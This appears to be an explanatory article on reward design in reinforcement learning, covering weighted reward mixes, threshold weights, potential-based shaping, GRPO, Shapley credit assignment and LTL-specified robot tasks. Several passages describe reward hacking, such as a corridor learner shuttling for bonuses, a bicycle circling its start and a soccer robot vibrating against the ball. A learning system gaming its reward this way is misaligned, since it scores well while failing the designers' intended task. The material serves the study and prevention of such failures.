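# Mixing a specification signal with a shaped reward: how the weight changes what a learner optimises

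## How a learner trades one reward against another

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the learner, by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment, such as a simulated road, an Atari game or a conversation with a user. It receives a number, the reward, after each action or at the end of an attempt, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Textbook problems usually have a single reward, but engineers often add several together. For example, they might give points for winning a game plus a small bonus for reaching new rooms, or a point for the right answer to a maths problem minus a small penalty for every extra word. The learner's behaviour depends on the size of these bonuses and penalties, and it can change abruptly. Increasing a bonus may have no effect on the best behaviour until the bonus passes a certain size, at which point it becomes best to give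 up the game and collect the bonus.

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action available in each state of the environment. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over the responses it might write to a prompt. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt), with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …, where g, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the choice of g with a short row of cells and a goal at one end. At g = 0, only the next reward counts, so nothing guides the learner until it is beside the goal. At g = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, while a value such as 0.9 favours the shortest path. A reward of 1 per step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − g),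 which is 10 at g = 0.9 and 100 at g = 0.99, so a learner with the higher value in effect looks ten times as far ahead.

Designers add rewards together because a single reward may not do both jobs of reward design well. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes these jobs as stating what the learner should accomplish and giving it feedback from which it can learn to do so. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot must travel from region A to region B. A reward given only at B states the task well but is sparse, so the robot may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A dense reward, such as minus the current distance to B, gives feedback at every step, but it also gives a relatively high reward to a robot that stops against the wrong side of a wall near B.

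The specification signal is the reward meant to measure whether the learner did the task. A shaped reward is a dense reward added to guide or speed up learning. Auxiliary reward is the broader term for any added component, including a reward for some further property such as brevity. Murphy illustrates the risk of added rewards with a football example, in which a player who earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly rather than try to win.

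### The weighted sum

Write R for the specification signal and F for the added reward. Engineers usually combine them in one of two ways:

R + wF  or  (1 − a)R + aF

The mixing weight is w in the first form and a in the second. Dividing R + wF by 1 + w gives R/(1 + w) + wF/(1 + w), which is the second form with a = w/(1 + w), or equivalently w = a/(1 − a). Dividing every reward by the same positive number divides every policy's return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, w = 1 matches a = 0.5, and w = 9 matches a = 0.9. Only a = 1 has no matching w, because it gives R zero weight.

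The weight w on the added reward F means little without the units of F. Doubling F and halving w leaves the total reward unchanged. Even with a weight of 0.01, if F gives 1 on each of a thousand steps and the task reward R gives 1 once, F can contribute ten times as much as R before discounting. Some training algorithms also rescale rewards before using them, so the effective weight, a component's real influence on learning, differs from the weight in the code.

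A fixed policy collects a discounted amount x of the specification signal and y of the added reward, and neither amount depends on w. Its combined return, x + wy, plotted against w, is a straight line that starts at height x and has slope y. Every policy has such a line. The best achievable combined return at a given w is the height of the highest line at that point. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as w increases.

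If the environment has finitely many states and actions, finitely many lines are enough to form the edge, so it consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains why. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) does at least as well as any other policy, and a finite problem has only finitely many such policies. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves convexity and piecewise linearity for any number of rewards.

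The same policy stays best along each straight piece, and another takes over at each kink. The new policy's line must be steeper to overtake the old one, so it must have started lower at w = 0. As w rises, each change of best policy therefore brings more of the added reward and less of the specification signal. The most important kink here is at the threshold weight, where the best policy for the mix stops being a best policy for R alone. If a designer tries weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the best behaviour stays the same, there is no kink in that range, but the best behaviour could still be different at 0.5.

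An intermediate weight need not produce intermediate behaviour. Park and colleagues use a small example with one state and three actions, which give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) in two rewards. At equal weights, the actions are worth 1.5, 1.5 and 1. At any other weights, one of the first two is worth more than 1.5, so the balanced third action is never best. As the weight passes one half, the best action switches from one that earns only one reward to one that earns only the other. Choosing between these two actions by coin toss averages 1.5 of each reward, but no weight makes this uniquely best, and at one half it only ties with them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a mining example in which the owner would like to dig where both minerals occur, but no pair of prices makes that site the most profitable.

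### A corridor with a bonus for stepping forward

In a small example, a learner starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5 and can step forward or back. The specification signal is a reward of 10 for reaching cell 5, which ends the episode. Because that reward is sparse, the designer adds a shaped reward of w for every forward step, including the last, but does not penalise steps back.

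Consider the learner in cell 4. A step forward earns 10 + w, and the episode is over. A step back to cell 3 earns nothing, but the next step forward earns w, and the learner is in cell 4 again with the same choice. Repeated for ever, this shuttle is worth

gw + g³w + g⁵w + … = gw/(1 − g²)

The two options tie when 10 + w = gw/(1 − g²), which gives the threshold weight:

w = 10(1 − g²)/(g² + g − 1)

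At g = 0.9 that is 1.9/0.71, or about 2.68. At g = 0.99 it is 0.199/0.9701, or about 0.205. These values correspond to a = 0.73 and a = 0.17 in the second form of the weighted sum.

The more patient learner is diverted by a bonus one-thirteenth the size, about 2 per cent of the prize for finishing. The learner receives that prize only once but collects bonuses for as long as it shuttles, and a more patient learner values later bonuses more. At g = 0.9 the endless shuttle is worth 4.7 bonuses, and at g = 0.99 nearly 50. If g is below about 0.618, the shuttle is worth less than the one bonus that comes with finishing, so no weight makes it worthwhile. A weight that is safe at one discount factor can therefore be unsafe at another, even with the same rewards.

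From the start in cell 0, only two policies matter. One goes straight to the goal, and the other goes to cell 4 and then moves back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever. With a discount factor of g = 0.9, the first is worth 6.56 + 4.10w, where 6.56 is the prize of 10 discounted over four steps, and the second is worth 6.55w.

| Weight w | Return from walking to the goal | Return from shuttling | Specification return of the best policy |
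|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 10.66 | 6.55 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 14.75 | 13.09 | 6.56 |
| 2.676 | 17.52 | 17.52 | 6.56 or 0 (tie) |
| 3 | 18.85 | 19.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.94 | 26.19 | 0 |

The last column stays at its maximum up to the threshold and is zero beyond it. The best combined return does not jump at the threshold, because the two policies have the same combined return there. Someone who watched only that total while raising the weight would see it climb slightly faster after 2.68 and might well take that as a good sign.

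An easy fix for this bonus is to subtract w for each step back, so that shuttling back and forth loses reward overall. Potential-based shaping generalises this fix. It sets the shaped reward equal to the discounted change in a fixed score assigned to each state, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The best policy, the trained policy and the intended one

The threshold weight shows which policy is best under the mix, but training may not reach that policy. In the corridor at w = 1 and g = 0.9, walking to the goal is worth 10.66 and shuttling is worth 6.55. A learner that has never reached cell 5, however, has been rewarded only for forward steps, so shuttling looks better to it. Whether it ever discovers otherwise depends on how it explores. The error can also work in the designer's favour. At w = 3, shuttling is worth slightly more than walking to the goal, but a learner that finds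 the goal early may keep walking there for the rest of training because it never shuttles long enough to discover the difference.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that learners often settle on policies well short of the best, and that stronger optimisation can then change their behaviour suddenly. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot for which better optimisation found a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. In the corridor at w = 3, a learner that walked at first and later discovered the shuttle would raise its combined return by about 4 per cent, but its specification return would fall to zero.

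The specification signal can itself be a poor statement of what the designer wanted. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example with no shaped reward, in which the task is to reach a target eventually. One action reaches the target immediately with probability one half and otherwise strands the learner permanently. Another leads to a state from which each further step reaches the target with some small probability, so the learner is certain to arrive eventually but may take a long time. A designer who meant "eventually" should prefer the second action. But if the reward is 1 for every step spent at the target, the discount factor is 0.9 and the small probability is 0.01, the first action is worth 4.5 and the second about 0.74.

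Changing the discount factor does not solve this problem, because for any value, the problem returns at some smaller probability. A theorem in the same tutorial shows more generally that for some tasks without a deadline, no discounted reward makes the right policy optimal in every environment. With a fixed deadline, a reward of 1 at the deadline if the learner has done the task and 0 if not avoids the problem, because the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to succeed.

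These problems need different remedies. If the mixing weight is above its threshold, lowering it helps. If the learner is stuck on a bad policy even though a better one would earn more reward, lowering the weight may make things worse, because only the dense reward gave it anything to learn from. If the specification signal is wrong, no choice of weight helps.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means raising the reward used in training while doing worse on what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and the learner scores well through behaviour that follows the rules but doesn't achieve what the designer wanted. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a glitch or gap in the environment lets the learner skip the challenge. The shuttle in the corridor is an example of the first kind, because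 the simulator works correctly and gives exactly the reward its designer specified.

Skalse and colleagues supplied a formal definition. Take two rewards, with returns J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies in a given environment. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. If no pair of policies does this, the rewards are unhackable. The definition assumes nothing about whether training finds the optimum, because it compares policies whether or not they are optimal.

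"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward of one point each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable with respect to what the owner wants. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

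A pair of rewards is unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state, with any probabilities for the actions), an unhackable pair must be trivial or equivalent. In a trivial pair, one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. In an equivalent pair, both rewards put all policies in the same order. The proof uses the fact that a return is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Small changes to the action probabilities can move those visit counts in every direction open to them, so some small change raises one return and lowers the other unless one return is constant or both rise in the same direction. The result also holds for the set of policies within some margin of the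 best, because that set still leaves room for small moves in every direction.

Applied to a mix, this result is much stricter than the threshold weight. In the corridor, R and R + wF are hackable at every w above zero. A timid policy that steps back on nearly every move and very rarely reaches cell 5 has a higher specification return than the shuttle, which earns none. But the shuttle collects far more bonus, so it has the higher combined return for any positive w, provided the timid policy reaches cell 5 rarely enough. At w = 1 the best policy still walks straight to the goal, even though the two rewards disagree about how to rank these two policies, neither of which anybody would want.

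For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. In the corridor, for example, if only deterministic policies are allowed, each one either walks to the goal or never arrives. The mix then reverses the specification signal's order exactly when w exceeds the threshold weight. Below that threshold the pair is unhackable, so a learner confined to such policies has a safe range of weights. Language models and most other modern learners choose actions with adjustable probabilities, so the formal guarantee is not available for them.

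This result is less alarming than it sounds. The paper that defines hackability calls the definition arguably too strict and stresses that hackability is far from actual hacking. The definition is symmetric, so a policy with a low training reward and a high true reward counts as evidence of hackability, even though training would be unlikely to find it. The definition also ignores how much the two rewards disagree, and the theorems cover finite environments whose rewards depend only on the current state and action. The definition is useful for showing that the claim "these two rewards can never conflict" is almost always false. How likely a conflict is in a given training run, and how much harm it does, are empirical questions.

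### Advantage and GRPO

Training adjusts the policy one action at a time, towards actions that do better than usual, whereas the table above compares whole policies. An action's advantage is the expected return from taking that action now and following the current policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. In the corridor at g = 0.9, for a learner whose current policy walks to the goal, the advantage of stepping back once from cell 4 is −1.19 at w = 1 and +0.23 at w = 3. The advantage changes sign at the threshold weight, and above that weight an accurate estimate of it pushes this learner towards the loop.

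For language models, estimating the "usual" return used to call for a second network of about the same size as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of responses (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* training runs), and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

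and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets that same value. If one response in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and theirs is about −0.58 each. Training makes the correct response more likely and the others less so. If all four earn the same, the numerators are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. The denominator is zero too, which is why implementations add a small constant to it, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.

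Adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change these advantages, apart from the effect of that small constant. So under GRPO, R + wF and (1 − a)R + aF with matching weights produce the same updates as well as the same best policy. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions where the responses' rewards vary little. This is one way a reward's effective weight can differ from the weight its designer chose.

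## The bicycle that rode in circles, and shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

A real experiment produced behaviour similar to the endless shuttle in the corridor. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set a learner the task of balancing a simulated bicycle and then riding it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start.

Balancing needed no shaped reward. In Randløv (1998), *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), the program's only reward was a penalty for falling over. At each time step, it received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight to one side. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres.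 Across 40 learners, learning to balance took an average of about 500 falls. Training stopped once the learner could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

An untrained rider falls constantly, so a penalty for falling is enough to teach it to balance. It will almost never reach a particular spot a kilometre away by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal. In their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they did not penalise riding away, and the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

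A rough calculation shows why circling was rewarding. If the bonus is proportional to the metres gained on the goal, each lap earns a bonus for one diameter, 40 to 100 metres, and the bicycle then moves the same distance away from the goal without penalty. After 10 to 25 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres of riding whatever the radius, it has collected as much bonus as it would on the whole trip to the goal, and it can keep circling for more. Circling earns only about a third as much bonus per metre as riding straight to the goal, so it suits a learner that discounts future reward only slightly, or one that has never found the goal.

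*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the bicycle as earning reward by riding in small circles near the goal. In the original account, it circled the start, and the fault was that moving away from the goal carried no penalty. Giving a bonus for being close to the goal would be a different mistake.

Forbes and colleagues also recount a case from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A soccer-playing robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand beside it and vibrate rapidly. Each new contact earned the reward, and breaking contact carried no penalty.

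Increasing the reward for the real goal may not help. In an example from Klassen's slides, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gives a total of 1. Without discounting, enough round trips will add up to more than the goal reward, whether that is 100 or a million.

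### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a fixed number P(s), called its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaped reward is

F = gP(s′) − P(s)

The theorem is that every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R alone, and the other way round.

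The quickest proof adds up the shaped rewards along one episode. If the learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[gP(s₁) − P(s₀)] + g[gP(s₂) − P(s₁)] + g²[gP(s₃) − P(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes gP(s₁) and the second contributes −gP(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at s₂ and at every later state except the last, leaving gⁿP(sₙ) − P(s₀) after n steps. If g is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, gⁿP(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. The total shaping reward for the episode is then −P(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started.

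Under R + wF, a policy with specification return J has a combined return of J − wP(s₀). Every policy from a given start gains or loses the same amount, so their order stays the same whether w is 0.01 or 10,000. In the form (1 − a)R + aF, the combined return is (1 − a)J − aP(s₀), and the order again stays the same for any a below 1. At a = 1 the specification signal has no weight, so these policies all tie.

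The same conclusion holds one decision at a time, which is how Klassen sets out the proof. Write Q(s, a) for the best return available after taking action a in state s. (This a is an action, not the mixing weight.) Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = average of [R + g · max Q(s′, b)]

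The average is over the states s′ that might come next, and the maximum is over the next action b. Subtract P(s) from both sides, then add and subtract gP(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − P(s) = average of [R + gP(s′) − P(s) + g · max(Q(s′, b) − P(s′))]

The shaping reward F is gP(s′) − P(s), so Q(s, a) − P(s) solves the Bellman equation for the reward R + F. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, P(s), so the best action stays best. A policy within some margin of the best for R + F is within the same margin for R.

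In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, R and R + wF are an equivalent pair, and therefore unhackable.

### Repairing the corridor and the soccer robot

In the corridor, set the potential to minus the distance to the goal. Cell 5 has potential 0, cell 4 has −1 and cell 3 has −2. Stepping forward from cell 4 pays w(0 + 1), which is w, and the episode ends. Stepping back from cell 4 pays w(1 − 2g), and the step forward again pays w(2 − g). One round trip is therefore worth

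w(1 − 2g) + gw(2 − g) = w(1 − g²)

Repeating the round trip forever multiplies its shaping by 1/(1 − g²), which gives exactly w. Finishing earns the same shaping, so only the prize of 10 makes the two returns differ. From cell 0, both policies earn 5w in shaping. At g = 0.9, walking to the goal returns 6.56 + 5w and shuttling returns 5w, so the gap is 6.56 at every weight. For a learner that walks to the goal, the advantage of one step back from cell 4 is also −1.9 at every weight, whereas with the old bonus it became positive once w passed the threshold.

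The soccer robot's potential should be c while it is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. Making contact then adds gc to the reward. Breaking contact on the next step subtracts c, which is gc after discounting, so the robot gains nothing by vibrating.

The g inside F is easy to leave out, but a designer who rewards only the change in potential, P(s′) − P(s), loses the guarantee. Over an episode, the discounted sum of this simpler reward is −P(s₀), as before, plus an extra reward of (1 − g)P(s), discounted as usual, each time the learner enters a state. This does no harm in the corridor, because the goal has the highest potential. The warehouse robot described earlier, however, could stop against the wrong side of a wall near its destination. If the way round first leads far from the destination, the extra reward favours staying by the wall, and a large enough weight can make that the best policy.

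### Why other bonuses are unsafe in an unknown environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from adding a potential-based term or rescaling as utility theory allows, any change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Suppose two routes of equal length lead from one state to another, and the added reward is larger on the first. A potential-based reward cannot differ between them, because its total depends only on the two end states. The added reward does not constrain the specification signal, so that signal could be higher on the second route, but by less than the difference in added reward. The learner should then take the second route, but the combined reward is higher on the first.

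A designer who knows the task can sometimes safely use a bonus that isn't potential-based, such as the original corridor bonus of w for each step forward. At g = 0.9, this bonus is harmless if the prize for finishing exceeds about 3.74w, so a designer who knows that the prize is 10 can safely choose w = 2. A designer who doesn't know the prize, or who plans to reuse the bonus in other corridors, cannot be sure that any positive w is safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a particular task. A known task can have many such changes, and potential-based shaping is the kind that requires no knowledge of the task.

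The converse shows only that such a bonus could go wrong in some environment. Many engineers have a simulator and can check whether it does in theirs, but that check doesn't assure them that the bonus will still be safe if the environment changes.

### Episodes that end and potentials that change

The proof relied on the last term, gⁿP(sₙ), shrinking to zero. If an episode ends after n steps, that term remains, and the learner can influence it by influencing the final state, sₙ.

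For instance, suppose the designer of the corridor measures distance to a beacon five cells beyond the goal. Every potential falls by 5, so cell 5 now has −5 and cell 4 has −6. At g = 0.9, finishing from cell 4 yields 10 for the goal and 1.5w in shaping, because 0.9 × (−5) + 6 = 1.5. Shuttling forever yields 6w. Shuttling therefore again yields more than finishing when w is above 10/4.5, or about 2.22, even though F still has the form that the theorem requires on every step.

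Forbes and colleagues describe the standard fix, which Marek Grześ published in 2017. The designer sets the potential to zero at the final step of every episode, whatever state the learner is in. The learner then receives 6w in shaping reward for finishing from cell 4, the same as for shuttling.

The repair can look perverse because it rewards the bicycle for crashing. Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal in metres, and it falls 900 metres from the goal. The fall ends the episode, so the potential jumps from −900 to 0 and the learner receives a shaped reward of 900w. But the total shaped reward for an episode that starts 1,000 metres from the goal is 1,000w whether the bicycle crashes at once, crashes later or arrives, so the penalty for falling and the reward for arriving still decide which policy is best. A learner that has only crashed so far may still take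 a while to find out that it would have received just as much shaped reward by staying upright.

Potentials can also change during training, for example if a second program estimates them. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each state keeps the potential it had when the learner visited it, because the state's two terms in the sum still cancel. If the designer recalculates both potentials at every step, the terms may not cancel.

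Letting the potential depend on the action as well is riskier. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning almost any added reward into a potential that varies with time and action. According to Forbes and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Paniz Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, proved that this method preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode, and that later actions may be worse for the original reward. The 2022 paper's replacement method reduces the weight on the shaped reward to zero during training. This restores the original best policy by removing the bonus, so the designer has to decide how long to keep it. Forbes and colleagues let the potential depend on a learner's whole history, so that it can cover bonuses for novelty.

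### The weight still affects learning

The theorem concerns the best policy and gives no bound on how long a learner will take to find it. That time depends a good deal on the size of the potential.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a running estimate of Q for each action, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as adding each state's potential to the initial estimates and training without shaping. Doubling w doubles the amount added. The learner gets a head start if the potential favours good states, but has more to unlearn if it favours bad ones.

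Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each state as its potential, when the designer can estimate it. In the corridor at g = 0.9, that return is 10 from cell 4 and 9 from cell 3. With w = 1, stepping forward then gives a reward of 0 in every cell, including the last, where the prize of 10 offsets the drop in potential. Stepping back from cell 4 gives 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The immediate reward equals the advantage of each action, so a learner that looks only one step ahead will walk to the goal.

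With w = 2, finishing from cell 4 gives an immediate reward of 10 − 20 = −10, while stepping back gives −3.8. Finishing is still best overall, since shuttling forever totals −20. But a learner that compares only immediate rewards would turn back at the last cell, because the potential, though good, is at the wrong scale.

A designer who already knew the best return from every state would not need to train anything, but cruder estimates can still help. Klassen describes a grid in the 1999 experiments where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move went the intended way with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. The experimenters divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps remaining. They used the negative of that number as the potential, and also tried half that value. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping sped up learning in a harder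 version, where the learner had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal.

Results are less encouraging on a more complicated body. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version sped up learning only marginally. But learning was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms, which may matter more than speed to an engineer who would otherwise spend days tuning weights.

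*Lecture Reward Engineering*, a set of teaching slides, puts a weight on the potential term and advises scaling it so that it doesn't override the task reward. This scaling isn't needed to preserve the best policy, since no finite weight on the potential term changes which policy is best. But the advice is sound for learning, as the corridor at w = 2 shows.

### Sharing out a fixed total

Another way to make a sparse reward dense is to spread it over the actions that earned it, while keeping the total the same.

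*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) describes Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards (SCAR), which does this for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called the reward model, learns to score responses by training on people's comparisons between them. It usually gives one score at the end of a response, so the training signal doesn't show which words deserved credit. SCAR divides the score among tokens or phrases using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each phrase's share is the average amount the score rises when that phrase is added, taken over every order in which the phrases could be added to the response.

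A response made of two phrases scores 10. The first phrase alone would score 2, the second alone 4, and an empty response 0. The first phrase adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The second adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The two values sum to 10, as Shapley values always sum to the full score minus the score of the empty response.

SCAR weights these shares by a parameter a between 0 and 1, and the final score by 1 − a. If there is no discounting and the empty response scores 0, a response that scores S earns aS from the shares and (1 − a)S from the final reward. The total is S for every a, so the choice of a doesn't change the best policy. If the empty response has a nonzero score, the total reward for every response to that prompt shifts by the same constant, and the best policy is still the same.

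This argument holds only if g = 1. Under discounting, earlier credit counts for more, so the total depends on where in the response the credit falls. For example, take two responses of two tokens each, with g = 0.9 and the final score given at the second token. Response X scores 10, with shares of 2 and 8. Response Y scores 9.8, with shares of 8 and 1.8. From the final score alone, X is worth 9 and Y is worth 8.82. From the shares alone, X is worth 9.2 and Y is worth 9.62. The mixed values of X and Y are equal at a = 0.3, and above that Y has the higher value despite its lower final score.

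So discounting gives SCAR a threshold weight, and long responses make the problem worse. With a discount factor g of 0.99, a unit of credit counts about 150 times as much as one that arrives 500 tokens later. Zhang's general definition of reinforcement learning requires g to be below 1, so under that definition the invariance does not hold exactly. A trainer can restore it by setting g = 1, or by discounting each share as if it arrived with the last token.

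Potential-based shaping doesn't have this problem, because its formula includes the discount factor. It can also reward the learner during the episode, while Shapley shares can't be assigned until the response is complete, since a phrase's contribution may depend on what follows it. But Shapley shares don't require the designer to invent a potential.

Zhang argues that earlier methods, which used the reward model to score unfinished responses, gave inaccurate rewards because the model had not trained on such text. The Shapley formula also requires scores for responses with parts missing, so it may have the same problem. But errors in those intermediate scores only move credit from one phrase to another without changing the total, much as a badly chosen potential slows learning without changing the best policy.

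Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, because a response of 20 phrases has about a million combinations of phrases to score. Anyone who approximates the shares has to check that they still add up to the full score. If they don't, the error varies from response to response, and the mixing parameter again affects which response is best.

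## Robots given a logical specification and a dense reward

Potential-based shaping suits a dense reward meant only to speed up learning, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Sometimes, though, the designer wants the dense reward to affect the best policy. For example, a patrol robot should complete its rounds in a way that saves energy. The energy reward needs enough weight to influence how the robot patrols, but not so much that the robot stops patrolling.

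Roboticists often state the task itself in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing a whole course of events. It combines simple facts, such as "the robot is in region A", using "and", "not" and a few words about time, chiefly "always" and "eventually". The instruction to visit A and B for ever and never enter C becomes

always (eventually A and eventually B) and always (not C)

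"Always eventually A" means that at every moment another visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot must keep coming back.

### From a formula to a reward

Standard software turns such a formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states that records the robot's progress. Four states are enough for this formula. In the first, the robot must next reach A, and in the second, B. Reaching B leads to the third, an accepting state, from which the robot must reach A again. Entering C leads to the fourth, a dead end. The robot satisfies the formula exactly when it visits the accepting state infinitely often.

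The learner sees the automaton's state as well as its own position, which gives it the memory it needs. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must walk back and forth between an office and a coffee room for ever. Halfway along the corridor, the robot's position alone doesn't determine which way it should go.

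The simplest specification signal is a reward of 1 for each arrival at the accepting state and 0 otherwise. Ordinary discounting would favour a quick gamble over a slow but certain route, as in the earlier example where one action reaches the target half the time. Eventual discounting avoids this by discounting for each arrival instead of each time step. The first arrival earns g, the second g², and so on, however long the learner takes between them. With g = 0.9, the gamble in that example is still worth 4.5, but the value of the slow route rises from 0.74 to 9.

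### Adding the environment's own reward

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, add this signal to a dense reward that the environment already provides. Write V for the return from satisfying the formula and E for the return from the environment's reward. The learner maximises

E + λV

In E + λV, λ multiplies the specification signal V. Dividing by λ gives V + E/λ, so the mixing weight on the dense reward E is w = 1/λ, which falls as λ rises.

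The paper gives a value of λ above which satisfaction always wins. Suppose that every policy without the greatest possible V falls short of it by more than some gap ε. Giving up the greatest V then costs more than λε. If the environment's reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, the most that the learner can gain in exchange is (r_max − r_min)/(1 − g). It is therefore never worthwhile when

λ > (r_max − r_min) / (ε(1 − g))

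Above this value, the environment's reward affects only the choice between policies that satisfy the formula equally well. With rewards between 0 and 1 and g = 0.98, the bound is 50/ε, which is 100 for a gap of ε = 0.5 and 5,000 for ε = 0.01.

But a high λ has no effect on a learner that never reaches the accepting state, because the satisfaction reward it multiplies is always zero. In FlatWorld, the simplest of the paper's three environments, a dot must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions forever and stay out of a blue one. It earns a bonus for visiting small purple regions scattered at random. A wandering dot soon finds a purple region but rarely completes a full round by chance. Even with λ at 1,000, learners trained on the plain satisfaction reward ignored the task and kept returning to places where purple regions cluster.

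### How CyclER rewards part of a round

Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER) gives credit for partial progress. Before training, it lists the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state without looping on the way. On a route with n transitions, each transition earns 1/n.

In the paper's worked example, the dot reaches red and then green before the episode ends. On the route red, green, yellow, it gets 1/3 twice. Another route requires red, then yellow and green at the same moment, and the dot gets 1/2 once for that. CyclER gives the reward only when the dot reaches the accepting state or the episode ends, and it uses the route with the highest total, here 2/3, so nobody has to work out in advance which routes are possible. Yellow and green don't overlap, so a designer who picked the second route by hand would reward progress towards something the dot could never do.

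Each transition earns its reward only once between visits to the accepting state. Otherwise a learner could collect reward forever by repeating part of a route without finishing it, much as the bicycle did. The rule also caps the reward for a round at 1, the same as the plain reward for completing it. Shah and colleagues prove that the best policy for this reward satisfies the formula with close to the highest possible probability, provided g is close enough to 1. The required value of g depends on how late a failing run can still visit an accepting state, which the designer may not know.

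The other two environments simulate a robot moving on a plane. In Zones, it must keep visiting four coloured areas forever, and the environment penalises it for entering hazards. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two buttons forever without touching moving obstacles, and bonus regions are scattered around. There CyclER also rewards the change in distance to the next target.

The paper compares CyclER with LCER, which uses the plain satisfaction reward and reuses each experience as if the automaton had been in other states. It also tests a version of LCER trained without the environment's reward. Two other baselines, TLTL and BHNR, score how close a run comes to satisfying the formula. For each method, the experimenters chose the λ that gave the best satisfaction. The table gives the average number of visits to the accepting state, followed by the environment's reward.

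| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0; 45.3 | 1.8; −27.8 | 2.6; 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0; 103.4 | 0.0; −3.8 | 0.0; 118.8 |
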